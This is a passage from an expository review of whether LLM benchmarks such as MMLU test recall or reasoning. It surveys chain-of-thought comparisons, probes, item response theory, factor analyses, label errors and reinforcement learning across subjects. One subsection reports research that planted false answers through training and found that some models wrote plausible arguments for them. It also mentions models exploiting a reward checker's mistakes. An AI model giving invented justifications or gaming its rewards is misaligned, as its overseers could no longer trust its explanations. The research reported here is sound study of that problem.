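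2. The parathyroid glands, which lie behind the thyroid, keep calcium levels up, so they have probably stopped working properly.
3. These glands get most of their blood from the inferior thyroid artery.
4. That artery is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, and a branch of this trunk is one of the four options.

A solver has to remember the anatomy in steps 3 and 4. But the loss of blood supply to the glands isn't mentioned in the question, so the solver has to infer it.

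Recall can even be safer than reasoning here. The question gives the man's parathyroid hormone as 200 pg/mL, which most laboratories today would consider high, although damaged glands should produce too little. (Older US exam tables gave a much higher normal range, which makes 200 low.) A careful solver using current values might hesitate, while one who simply associates low calcium after thyroid surgery with the inferior thyroid artery would answer correctly.

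### The same question for different solvers

An experienced surgeon may remember the answer to the thyroid question from similar cases, while a medical student has to work it out. Whether a question calls for recall or reasoning therefore depends on who is answering it as well as on the question itself.

Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about practice. A model that has seen only three grade-school word problems like those in GSM8K may well have to reason to solve a fourth. After seeing 10,000, it can probably solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern, even if it has never seen that exact problem.

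Simple facts can also go either way. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives an example about the early history of the band Oasis, where the answer is the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may have stored that fact. If it hasn't, it may still get there by combining three others: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a famous music club there in the 1990s, and the club hosted early gigs by new bands. (This inference is only a good guess, since Manchester had other clubs.)

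A designer who labels a question "reasoning" assumes something about what the solver already knows. The label can also become outdated, because a model trained on millions of worked solutions may recall a calculation that GPT-3 would have had to work out in 2020.

### Accuracy with and without written steps

The most common way to check whether an exam requires reasoning is to compare a model's accuracy when it answers immediately with its accuracy when it first writes a chain of thought. Theory suggests the two will differ, because a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Nwadike and colleagues, drawing on results in complexity theory, argue that a single pass can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later passes and take as many steps as the problem needs.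 If written steps greatly improve accuracy on an exam, the exam probably contains problems that need them.

*MMLU-Pro* reports this comparison for five models of 2024.

| Model | MMLU, direct answer | Change with written steps | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | Change with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | +1.5 | 53.5% | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | −0.2 | 48.4% | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | +1.4 | 47.5% | +8.2 |
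| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | −3.9 | 31.5% | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | −3.6 | 27.0% | +6.7 |

When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it made about 12% fewer errors on MMLU and 41% fewer on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o had less room to improve on MMLU, but that doesn't explain the difference, because each percentage is a share of the errors it made without written steps. The result is consistent with MMLU-Pro's designers having added questions that need long calculations.

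*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 14 models, without giving them solved examples. Chain-of-thought improved every model's MMLU score, by 3.2 points on average, and the average gain on MMLU-Pro was 10.3 points. GPT-4o gained 4.1 points on MMLU instead of 1.5, so the size of the gain depends on the prompt. It also depends on the model. Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the 14, gained 4.6 points on MMLU and only 0.3 on MMLU-Pro. It probably couldn't carry out the steps that the harder MMLU-Pro questions need, so its smaller gain there is poor evidence that they require less reasoning than MMLU questions.

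To see which questions benefited, Sprague and colleagues also separated cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign from all the others. Cases with an equals sign accounted for up to 95% of the gain on MMLU. In the rest, models were almost as accurate when they answered immediately. The rule is crude, because an equals sign in the response depends on how the model writes its answer, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it.

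A wider survey in the same paper found a similar pattern across 110 papers that compared answering with and without written steps. The steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Moral scenarios is an exception among MMLU's humanities subjects because models answer it better when they write out their steps. Sprague and colleagues point out that each question asks for verdicts on two actions at once, which makes it a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. The written steps may therefore help more with keeping track of the two verdicts than with moral reasoning.

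Questions without an equals sign can still require reasoning. In another experiment, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that written steps mainly helped with carrying it out. Models usually did even better when they wrote the plan as a program and let a computer run it. Comparing results with and without written steps is therefore a good way to detect long calculations, but it can miss the two or three easily tracked inferences that a legal question may require. Written steps brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts.

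### What GPT-4o got wrong on MMLU-Pro

Studying a model's mistakes is another way to find out what a test requires. Expert annotators for *MMLU-Pro* judged the causes of 120 randomly chosen wrong answers from GPT-4o. They attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. The remaining 14% included failures to choose an option, misread questions and errors in the test itself.

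Knowledge thus remained a major obstacle even on a test designed to emphasize reasoning. With only 120 cases, the difference between 39% and 35% could easily be chance. The categories also overlap. *MMLU-Pro* lists incorrect financial calculations and misapplied principles of optics as examples of missing knowledge, but another annotator might have put either under reasoning. An analysis of mistakes also leaves out the knowledge that GPT-4o had and must have needed for many of the questions it answered correctly.

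### Steps that help a model remember

The main objection to the chain-of-thought test is that writing can help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines simple factual questions that have no intermediate steps. With reasoning switched on, models could answer questions that they could almost never answer without it. The paper attributes this to two causes. The extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text is about, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

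*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that thinking makes factual answers more accurate mainly by helping the model find facts it has stored. The paper also considers two other explanations: that thinking makes the model's answers more varied, and that it lets the model derive facts it hasn't stored.

The pattern that Sprague and colleagues found can reverse in models trained to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added the phrase "think step-by-step" to prompts for four such models. This improved their recall on two sets of factual questions, by 1.1% and 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but did not help on MATH. The suggested reason is that reinforcement learning had already trained the models to reason well about mathematics but not to search their stored knowledge as thoroughly. Although the gains are small, using the phrase's benefit to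 measure how much reasoning a question requires would wrongly rank trivia above competition mathematics.

A chain of thought may also work partly as a collection of cues. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) gave models fragments of a chain of thought before they answered MMLU-Pro questions. In one configuration, accuracy was 49.8% with no chain and 79.7% with the full chain. The smallest fragments raised it to 66.3%, and somewhat larger ones to 75.9%. The paper concludes that models can use short, local cues without reconstructing the whole argument. However, a fragment may contain an intermediate result that took reasoning to produce, so the experiment is better evidence of how models use a chain of thought than of what it takes to write one.

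### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Conversely, a model may reason without writing out any steps. A single forward pass runs through many layers, which may be enough for a short inference, so a correct immediate answer doesn't prove that the model recalled it.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for DeepSeek-R1's answers before the model wrote them. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, the probes predicted the final answer significantly better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually. The paper takes this as a sign that the model relies more on its written reasoning on GPQA-Diamond. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the probes were trained on activity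 from MMLU questions and then applied to GPQA-Diamond.

A partial replication did not find the same effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, a probe identified the final answer letter 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% expected from always choosing the most common letter. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy was 91.5%. The replication used a different kind of probe and one of its planned controls failed, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to assume that every reasoning model settles on its MMLU answers early.

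When a probe can read an answer early, the model may have remembered it or inferred it quickly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in arithmetic word problems, some of which models solve without written reasoning. It tries to resolve the ambiguity by changing the questions.

### Changing the question

Researchers can paraphrase a question, which changes the words but keeps the meaning, or make a meaning-changing edit, which keeps most of the words but changes the correct answer. The three ways of answering should lead to different results.

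| How the model answers | After a paraphrase | After a meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim memory | Often wrong | Often repeats the old answer |
| Flexible recall | Usually correct | Correct only if it has stored the new answer too |
| Reasoning | Usually correct | Usually correct |

Paraphrases alone can't separate flexible recall from reasoning. Edits that change a question's meaning are more informative, especially in mathematics, where changing a number creates a problem whose answer the model is unlikely to have stored. Such edits are harder to make in history, because changing a detail of a real event usually produces a question about something that never happened.

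*LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions about supplied passages to contradict their original meaning, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining information from several passages, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions. This is strong evidence that the model was recalling answers, though Claude 3 Haiku was small even when Anthropic released it in 2024.

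*MemoReason* (2026) applied the idea to nine models by replacing the real people, places and other entities in a document with invented ones, while keeping everything needed to answer the questions. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did significantly worse on questions that required reasoning. On arithmetic questions, six models dropped significantly, by between 4.7% and 7.2%. When the replacement left the answer unchanged, only three of the nine did significantly worse overall. Unfamiliar names could make a document harder to follow in both cases, but the losses were more consistent when remembering the original answer could no longer help, so memory had probably been supporting what looked like pure reasoning.

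These drops are modest, however. Most of the models' ability to reason about arithmetic survived the change.

Another approach keeps the questions unchanged and sorts them by how well the model can reconstruct them. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested which medical exam questions each of twelve models could reconstruct. The models scored 7.4 points higher on those questions than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when the answer options were hidden. Some of the gap may arise because widely copied questions cover common conditions, which are easier. The paper also compared larger and smaller models from the same developers. The questions that only the larger model answered correctly tended to be ones it reconstructed less well, so verbatim memory doesn't explain why larger models do better.

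### Removing the correct option

Changing the answer options instead of the question works in any subject. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in 13,346 MMLU questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model can no longer succeed by picking the option it most strongly associates with the question. The models tested lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy.

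| Model | Original MMLU questions | Correct option replaced | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the least. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that ordinary MMLU scores hide large differences in reasoning ability.

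The results suggest that this conclusion is too strong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because "none of the others" is rarely correct in the exams that models learn from. A model that avoids this option would do badly on the altered questions even if it could reason.

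The altered questions also don't always require reasoning. A model that firmly remembers that human somatic cells have 46 chromosomes can choose "None of the other answers" just by checking that 46 isn't listed. Conversely, some exam questions ask for the best answer, and if that answer is missing, a good solver may reasonably choose the second best.

A private exam provides the most useful evidence about memory. Sánchez Salido and colleagues repeated the experiment with 950 university-entrance questions from UNED, a Spanish university, that had never been public. Accuracy fell by about 50% on average, close to the 57% drop on MMLU. Models could not have memorized the private questions, so verbatim memory of the test can explain only a small part of the drop on MMLU. Flexible recall and avoidance of the new option could explain much of the rest.

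The reasoning models' advantage may also come partly from the prompt. All the models received the same instructions without solved examples, but models such as o3-mini write out their reasoning by default. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that chain-of-thought prompting might have changed the results for the other models.

### Planted memories and misleading hints

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* tests more directly whether reasoning models retrieve their answers or derive them. The researchers interfered with both retrieval and reasoning in eleven open models, using only questions that each model had answered correctly. They planted false memories by training the model to associate a question with a wrong answer. They interfered with reasoning by adding a misleading hint to the end of the model's chain of thought, such as a claim that a reliable expert favored another option.

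Either intervention could change a model's final answer. When the false memory and the hint pointed to the same wrong answer, they were more effective together than alone. When they pointed to different answers, the model sometimes followed the memory and sometimes the hint. Models resisted both kinds of interference best on MMLU's mathematics and logic questions, and larger models were more resistant than smaller ones.

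Some models also wrote plausible arguments for the false answers the researchers had planted. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did this more often than those the paper classes as trained with reinforcement learning. A convincing chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model derived its answer. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still favor judging models by their written steps. They recommend changing a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

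The experiment shows that memory can override reasoning, but not how often this happens in normal use. A model that accepts a planted answer after repeated training on it may still have reasoned its way to the original answer. The hints are also an odd test of reasoning, because an expert's opinion isn't a step in an argument. A model that rejects the hint may be confident in its own reasoning, as the paper assumes, or it may remember the answer. The results in mathematics are more persuasive because false memories were less effective there too.

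### Recall and reasoning inside a model

If recall and reasoning used separate parts of a model, researchers could in principle check which part was active. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for such parts in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Switching off the components most active in recall reduced accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Switching off the reasoning components reduced accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions.

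This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the study used only 30 questions of each type. One of its sample reasoning questions also shows how hard it is to label questions as recall or reasoning. The model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and must say which continent Paris is in. It is meant to combine the two statements, but almost any model will already have memorized the answer.

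Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had GPT-4o rate every MMLU-Pro question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning) instead of dividing the questions strictly into two types. They then calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between questions with high and low ratings, also including questions from other tests. This difference defines a direction, and each question's position along it closely matched GPT-4o's rating, with rank correlations of 0.84 in Llama-3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

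Some of that agreement is expected, because the same ratings helped define the direction. But Hong and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity along the direction improved its answers to reasoning questions, and pushing it the opposite way improved its answers to memory questions. The direction therefore captures something the model uses, not only GPT-4o's ratings.

The questions formed a continuum from recall to reasoning. Programming tasks, which call for both, fell near the middle. Subject mattered less than the kind of thinking required, and questions that needed a lot of reasoning fell on the same side whether they were about physics or history. A designer who wants more reasoning in a dataset therefore has to select individual questions for it, because using more science questions and fewer history questions would be only a rough substitute.

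## Whether one MMLU score mixes two abilities

MMLU's questions range from nearly pure recall to problems that need several steps of reasoning. A single score can be a fair summary if models that are good at one are equally good at the other. But if some models are much better at recall than at reasoning, a single score doesn't show that difference, and the mix of questions determines which kind of model scores higher.

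Paquin and Jain used the answers of 1,000 models to test whether one MMLU score mixes two abilities. They applied item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams taken by people.

### Item response theory

Plain accuracy gives every question the same value. Item response theory instead estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from a table of who answered what correctly. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

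P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))).

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. The average test-taker usually has an ability of 0, and most fall between −2 and 2. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination parameter, a, determines how steeply that probability rises with ability.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%, of answering correctly. A model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.3, their chances would be 57% and 43%, and the question would hardly separate the two models.

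The method gives more weight to questions with high discrimination when it estimates a model's ability. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates if they miss questions with different discrimination.

The two-parameter formula doesn't account for guessing, although even a very weak model gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A three-parameter version adds a floor, so the probability becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × P, where P is the two-parameter probability. The model with an 18% chance would then have a 39% chance.

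"Ability" here means a statistical summary of performance on one test. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) warn against interpreting it as a general measure of intelligence or reasoning.

### A correlation of 0.965

Paquin and Jain took their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the website Hugging Face of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The 1,000 models range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. Each answered all 14,042 questions, giving about 14 million answers. The difficulty estimates are very stable, correlating at 0.992 when Paquin and Jain estimated them separately from two random halves of the models.

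They then represented each model with two abilities, one for the 3,153 STEM questions and one for the other 10,889. If the two abilities correlated perfectly, one number per model would be enough. The estimated correlation was 0.965. A simpler calculation, which compared equal-sized sets of STEM and non-STEM questions and corrected for chance error, gave 0.977, and none of its 200 random repetitions reached 1.

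Paquin and Jain tested whether the second ability was worth adding by hiding 5% of the answers and predicting them with one ability per model, then with two. The predictions were better with two, and the improvement was far too consistent to be chance. But it was tiny. Averaged over about 704,000 hidden answers, it was equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of 50.02% instead of 50.00%.

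Most models have nearly equal STEM and non-STEM abilities. Paquin and Jain put both on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and 83.5% of the models were within 0.25 of having equal abilities. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was a clear exception, as its STEM ability was 0.88 higher than its non-STEM ability.

### Predicting difficulty from the wording

STEM questions could also differ from the others in what makes them hard. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's text, excluding the answer options. The features include the longest chain of operations, sentence complexity, word rarity, use of negation and the density of named entities, such as people and places. If STEM questions are hard because of reasoning and the others because of obscure facts, these features should predict difficulty differently in the two groups.

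Together, the nine features explain only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. When Paquin and Jain tested the predictions on held-out questions, the features explained 7.3% in STEM and 3.6% elsewhere. A neural network given the whole question, including the options, explained 12.7% across the test, and the subject's name alone explained 13.5%. Most of what makes an MMLU question hard apparently can't be predicted from its wording, at least with these methods.

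Whether the nine features have different effects in STEM and other subjects depends on how strict the test is. If every question counts as independent evidence, five of them do. But questions within a subject share sources and style, so the effective number of observations is closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions. When Paquin and Jain allowed for this and for testing nine features at once, only the effect of named-entity density still differed reliably (p = 0.014). A joint test of all nine features was borderline (p = 0.060).

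In STEM, questions with a higher density of named entities were harder. Each standard deviation of density was associated with a 0.14 standard deviation increase in difficulty. Outside STEM there was essentially no relationship. Paquin and Jain suggest that a name in a STEM question adds a constraint for the model to handle, while a name in a history question helps it remember the answer.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Another possibility is that the feature partly measures how many numbers a STEM question contains. SpaCy, the software they used to find named entities, labels numbers, dates and quantities as entities by default, so this could happen if they kept those labels.

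### The claim about retrieval

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU's overall score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability". They point out that 78% of the questions are outside STEM and that overall rankings follow non-STEM accuracy more closely. This evidence supports their conclusion only if non-STEM accuracy mostly measures retrieval, which they adopt as a working hypothesis.

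STEM is a rough stand-in for reasoning. Paquin and Jain note that college biology needs a lot of recall and that formal logic, a non-STEM subject, needs inference. They used MMLU's own grouping so that nobody could accuse them of drawing the line to suit their results. This is a good reason, but it doesn't mean the groups measure recall and reasoning. Their conclusion may still be roughly right, because writing out steps helps little on most MMLU questions, but that evidence comes from other studies.

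Paquin and Jain's most practical result is that 11 (22%) of the 50 models with the highest overall scores are not among the top 50 in STEM. Some models would drop out with any smaller set of questions, because a score based on fewer questions is noisier. Random sets of questions as large as the STEM set displaced 14.4% of the top 50 on average, and random sets of 19 whole subjects, the number in STEM, displaced 22.4%. Ranking by STEM therefore changes the top 50 about as much as ranking by 19 random subjects, which makes the result a weaker reason to report STEM separately. Paquin and Jain accept that the 22% isn't independent evidence of two abilities and present it as a drawback for people who choose models by their overall score.

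They also report that stronger models lose more accuracy as STEM questions require deeper reasoning. The correlation behind this was −0.77, but simulated answers with no such effect built in gave −0.90, because a weak model already close to 25% accuracy has little left to lose.

When Paquin and Jain included the guessing floor in their formula, a small effect remained. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly before any allowance for guessing, increasing the reasoning depth by one standard deviation lowers that chance to 43% for a model of average ability and to 40% for one that is a standard deviation better.

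The study supports a narrower claim than its headline. Among these models, STEM and non-STEM ability are very similar but not identical, and at least one feature of the wording relates to difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM questions. The overall score describes most of the models well but misrepresents a few that are unusually strong in STEM. The sample includes no closed models such as GPT and Claude, so it is unknown whether these findings hold for them. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 1,000 entries come from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

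### One general factor or several

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* compares the accuracy of 4,272 models from the same leaderboard in 56 MMLU subjects, excluding miscellaneous. The correlations between pairs of subjects range from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The paper also estimates each model's general ability and compares the resulting ranking of models with their ranking in each subject.

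| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Formal logic | 0.961 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Several mathematical subjects depart from the general ranking, as a split between recall and reasoning would predict. But two other subjects do not fit that split. Global facts, whose questions are nearly pure recall, departs from the ranking more than any subject except college mathematics, and formal logic, which tests reasoning, stays close to it.

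The low figures may also be partly noise. Global facts and college mathematics have only about 100 questions each. Half of the models with a recorded size had about 7 billion parameters, so many models may have been guessing at college mathematics. In a separate analysis of 6,544 model entries, Takayama and Shimizu estimated that 58 of the 100 college mathematics questions did not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

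They also asked whether the questions within a subject measure one thing. In high school psychology, a single component accounts for 64% of the variation in the questions' correlation matrix, compared with only 21% in high school mathematics. The lower figure might mean that the mathematics questions require many different skills, but those questions also separated these models very poorly. If one model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a model whose ability is one standard deviation higher has a 57% chance at the average discrimination in high school mathematics, and a 96% chance at the average in high school government and politics.

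Other researchers have looked for general abilities across whole benchmarks. They mostly use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Two studies of more recent models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), each found a single dominant factor.

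| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor and a knowledge and reading factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | A first factor with 74.5% of the variance the tests share |

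The number of factors depends on the models, the tests and the rule for deciding whether to keep another factor. Near-duplicate models are a particular concern. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed similar ones until 591 remained, but they got much the same results from less strictly filtered sets of 1,599 and 2,415.

The study by Burnell and colleagues best supports the idea that MMLU mixes two abilities. MMLU scores were associated with both the reasoning factor (with a loading, or strength of association, of 0.64) and the comprehension factor (0.45). Scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, were associated mainly with the comprehension factor, and scores on the GSM8K word problems almost exclusively with the reasoning factor. But 29 models is a small sample for this method, and the three factors fit the data rather poorly.

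A dominant factor can also leave out useful information. Zhu's standard test justified only one factor. Yet when he withheld each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation and a simple average explained 77%. (The advantage reversed with another family of prediction methods, though these predicted less well overall.)

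The additional information may concern something other than recall and reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a single capability scale, cites an analysis whose second component was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. This profile was common among Claude models.

Reasoning models may have made scores on different benchmarks less correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) finds that the main component of four benchmarks, including MMLU, accounts for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that a second component now separates deep search from broad recall, which is the split Paquin and Jain were looking for. However, the later group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to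 confirm the split.

### Why a high correlation doesn't show a shared process

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued since 1904 about what this means. Krakauer distinguishes the general factor, which is this statistical regularity, from general intelligence, a single capacity that would cause it. The regularity can arise without such a capacity, for example if each test draws on many small processes and the tests share some of them.

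Size and training are an obvious common cause of language models' scores. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers often keep the sizes of frontier models secret, so Zhu used release dates instead, which accounted for about half the variation in his main factor.

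A small calculation shows how far a common cause can go. Suppose a model's recall score is its scale plus an independent quirk, and its reasoning score is its scale plus a different independent quirk. If each quirk has a variance of 1 and scale has a variance of V, the correlation between the two scores is

V / (V + 1).

With V = 27.6, the correlation is 0.965, the same as Paquin and Jain's estimate, although recall and reasoning have nothing in common here except scale. If a researcher compares only models of similar scale, so that V falls to 2.76, the correlation drops to 0.73 even though the abilities are the same. Paquin and Jain's largest model has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, so a high correlation was to be expected.

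A correlation across models describes which models do well, not how they answer questions. A larger model is more likely to recall that human cells have 46 chromosomes and also more likely to add up the powers of i correctly, so scores on the two questions can correlate even if models recall one answer and calculate the other. Experiments that change the questions or interfere with a model's reasoning are better for finding out how it reached an answer.

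A low correlation between scores in two subjects is also poor evidence that the subjects require different processes. Two models could rank differently in law and virology because one was trained on more legal text, even if the questions in both subjects test only recall.

### Label errors

All of these analyses treat MMLU's answer key as correct, but an estimated 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The estimate comes from MMLU-Redux, a dataset that Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) made for *Are We Done with MMLU?* by having 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for unclear questions, unclear options, missing correct answers, multiple correct answers and wrong keys.

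The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error, and about a third had a wrong answer key. The error rate was above 20% in logical fallacies and college chemistry, and above 10% in several other subjects, including professional law, formal logic and global facts. In one formal logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong, although the two are equivalent. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

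When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that has memorized the key gets the point over one that works out the right answer. In professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorization.

Errors in the questions can also change rankings. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions but tied for first on the error-free ones. However, only 43 of the checked virology questions were error-free, and first and fifth place differed by one question, so the new ranking is hardly more trustworthy.

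A wrong answer key also distorts item response theory estimates, because a question looks hard when capable models are repeatedly marked wrong on it. Paquin and Jain matched nearly 6,000 of their questions to the experts' checks. The faulty questions had an average estimated difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. They were more common outside STEM (7.0%) than in it (4.7%).

Another warning sign is that better models do no better on some questions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* estimated zero discrimination for 2,589 of 13,232 questions. Average accuracy on them was 17.1%, which is worse than guessing, so the models must have favored particular options that the answer key marks as wrong. Many of these questions are in virology, college chemistry, formal logic and professional law, where label errors are common. But an error rate of 6.5% across all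 13,232 questions would give only about 860 faulty ones, so label errors could explain at most a third of the 2,589. Many of the others probably have a wrong option that small models are especially likely to choose.

Paquin and Jain repeated their analysis of the wording without the questions known to be faulty, and the difference between STEM and the rest remained. They do not report the correlation between the two abilities without those questions. Since the case for two abilities depends on the small gap between 0.965 and 1, it would be worth estimating that correlation again using only the questions the experts judged sound.

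## What reinforcement learning on mixed subjects teaches

Answer keys matter even more in training than in tests. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, every reward depends on the key, so the need for a key limits which subjects developers can cover.

The third premise of the argument for broad coverage is that training across subjects makes a model better at them. Supervised training on data built from subject maps gave little support for this. Reinforcement learning allows a better test because two groups of researchers have trained the same model once on mathematics alone and once on a mixture of subjects.

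### Why mathematics came first

Most of this research uses a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several attempts at each question, and a program gives each a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

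Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, no attempt differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

The method needs only final answers that a program can mark, not worked solutions. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says researchers started with mathematics because competitions and exams supply a huge number of problems, and because simple rules can check whether two numbers or equations are the same. Programming has a similar advantage, because a computer can run the model's code on test cases.

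### Making law and history checkable

The simplest way to check an answer in law or history is to use multiple choice, so that the program only compares letters. But this also rewards the model for lucky guesses. If it guesses blindly eight times on a four-option question, it has a 90% chance of being right at least once, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

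Another option is to keep only questions with short answers. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, discarded open-ended questions whose answers had more than ten words. For the rest, the model's answer had to match the key exactly, so the model could lose the reward for a correct answer in slightly different words.

Ma and colleagues instead trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to judge whether two answers mean the same. For a question about the work done in pushing a box, the reference answer was "4.9 J" and the answer being checked was "4.9 N·m", which is equal. Their rule-based program rejected this answer, but the small model accepted it. Out of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash marked correct, the rules accepted 22.2% and the small model 78.7%. But the sample contains no answers that Gemini marked wrong, so we can't tell from it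 how often the small model accepts wrong answers. The choice of checker made a smaller difference to training. After 120 steps, a model trained with the small checker scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.1% for one trained with the rules.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes VeriFree, a method that trains the model to raise the probability it gives to the reference answer after its own reasoning. VeriFree needs a reference answer but no checker, so the model can't learn to exploit a checker's mistakes.

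All these methods favor some parts of a subject over others. The year of a treaty is easy to check, but an explanation of why the treaty failed usually isn't. A legal question with a short answer, such as whether a contract is valid, can still require reasoning, but a model can guess a yes-or-no answer correctly half the time. Checkable questions in the humanities therefore probably involve more recall than the humanities as a whole do.

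### Nemotron-CrossThink

Akter and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, made the most detailed comparison of subject mixtures. They used six sources of questions, three general and three mathematical, and first trained a separate copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on each source for 250 steps.

| Source | Type | Examples | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
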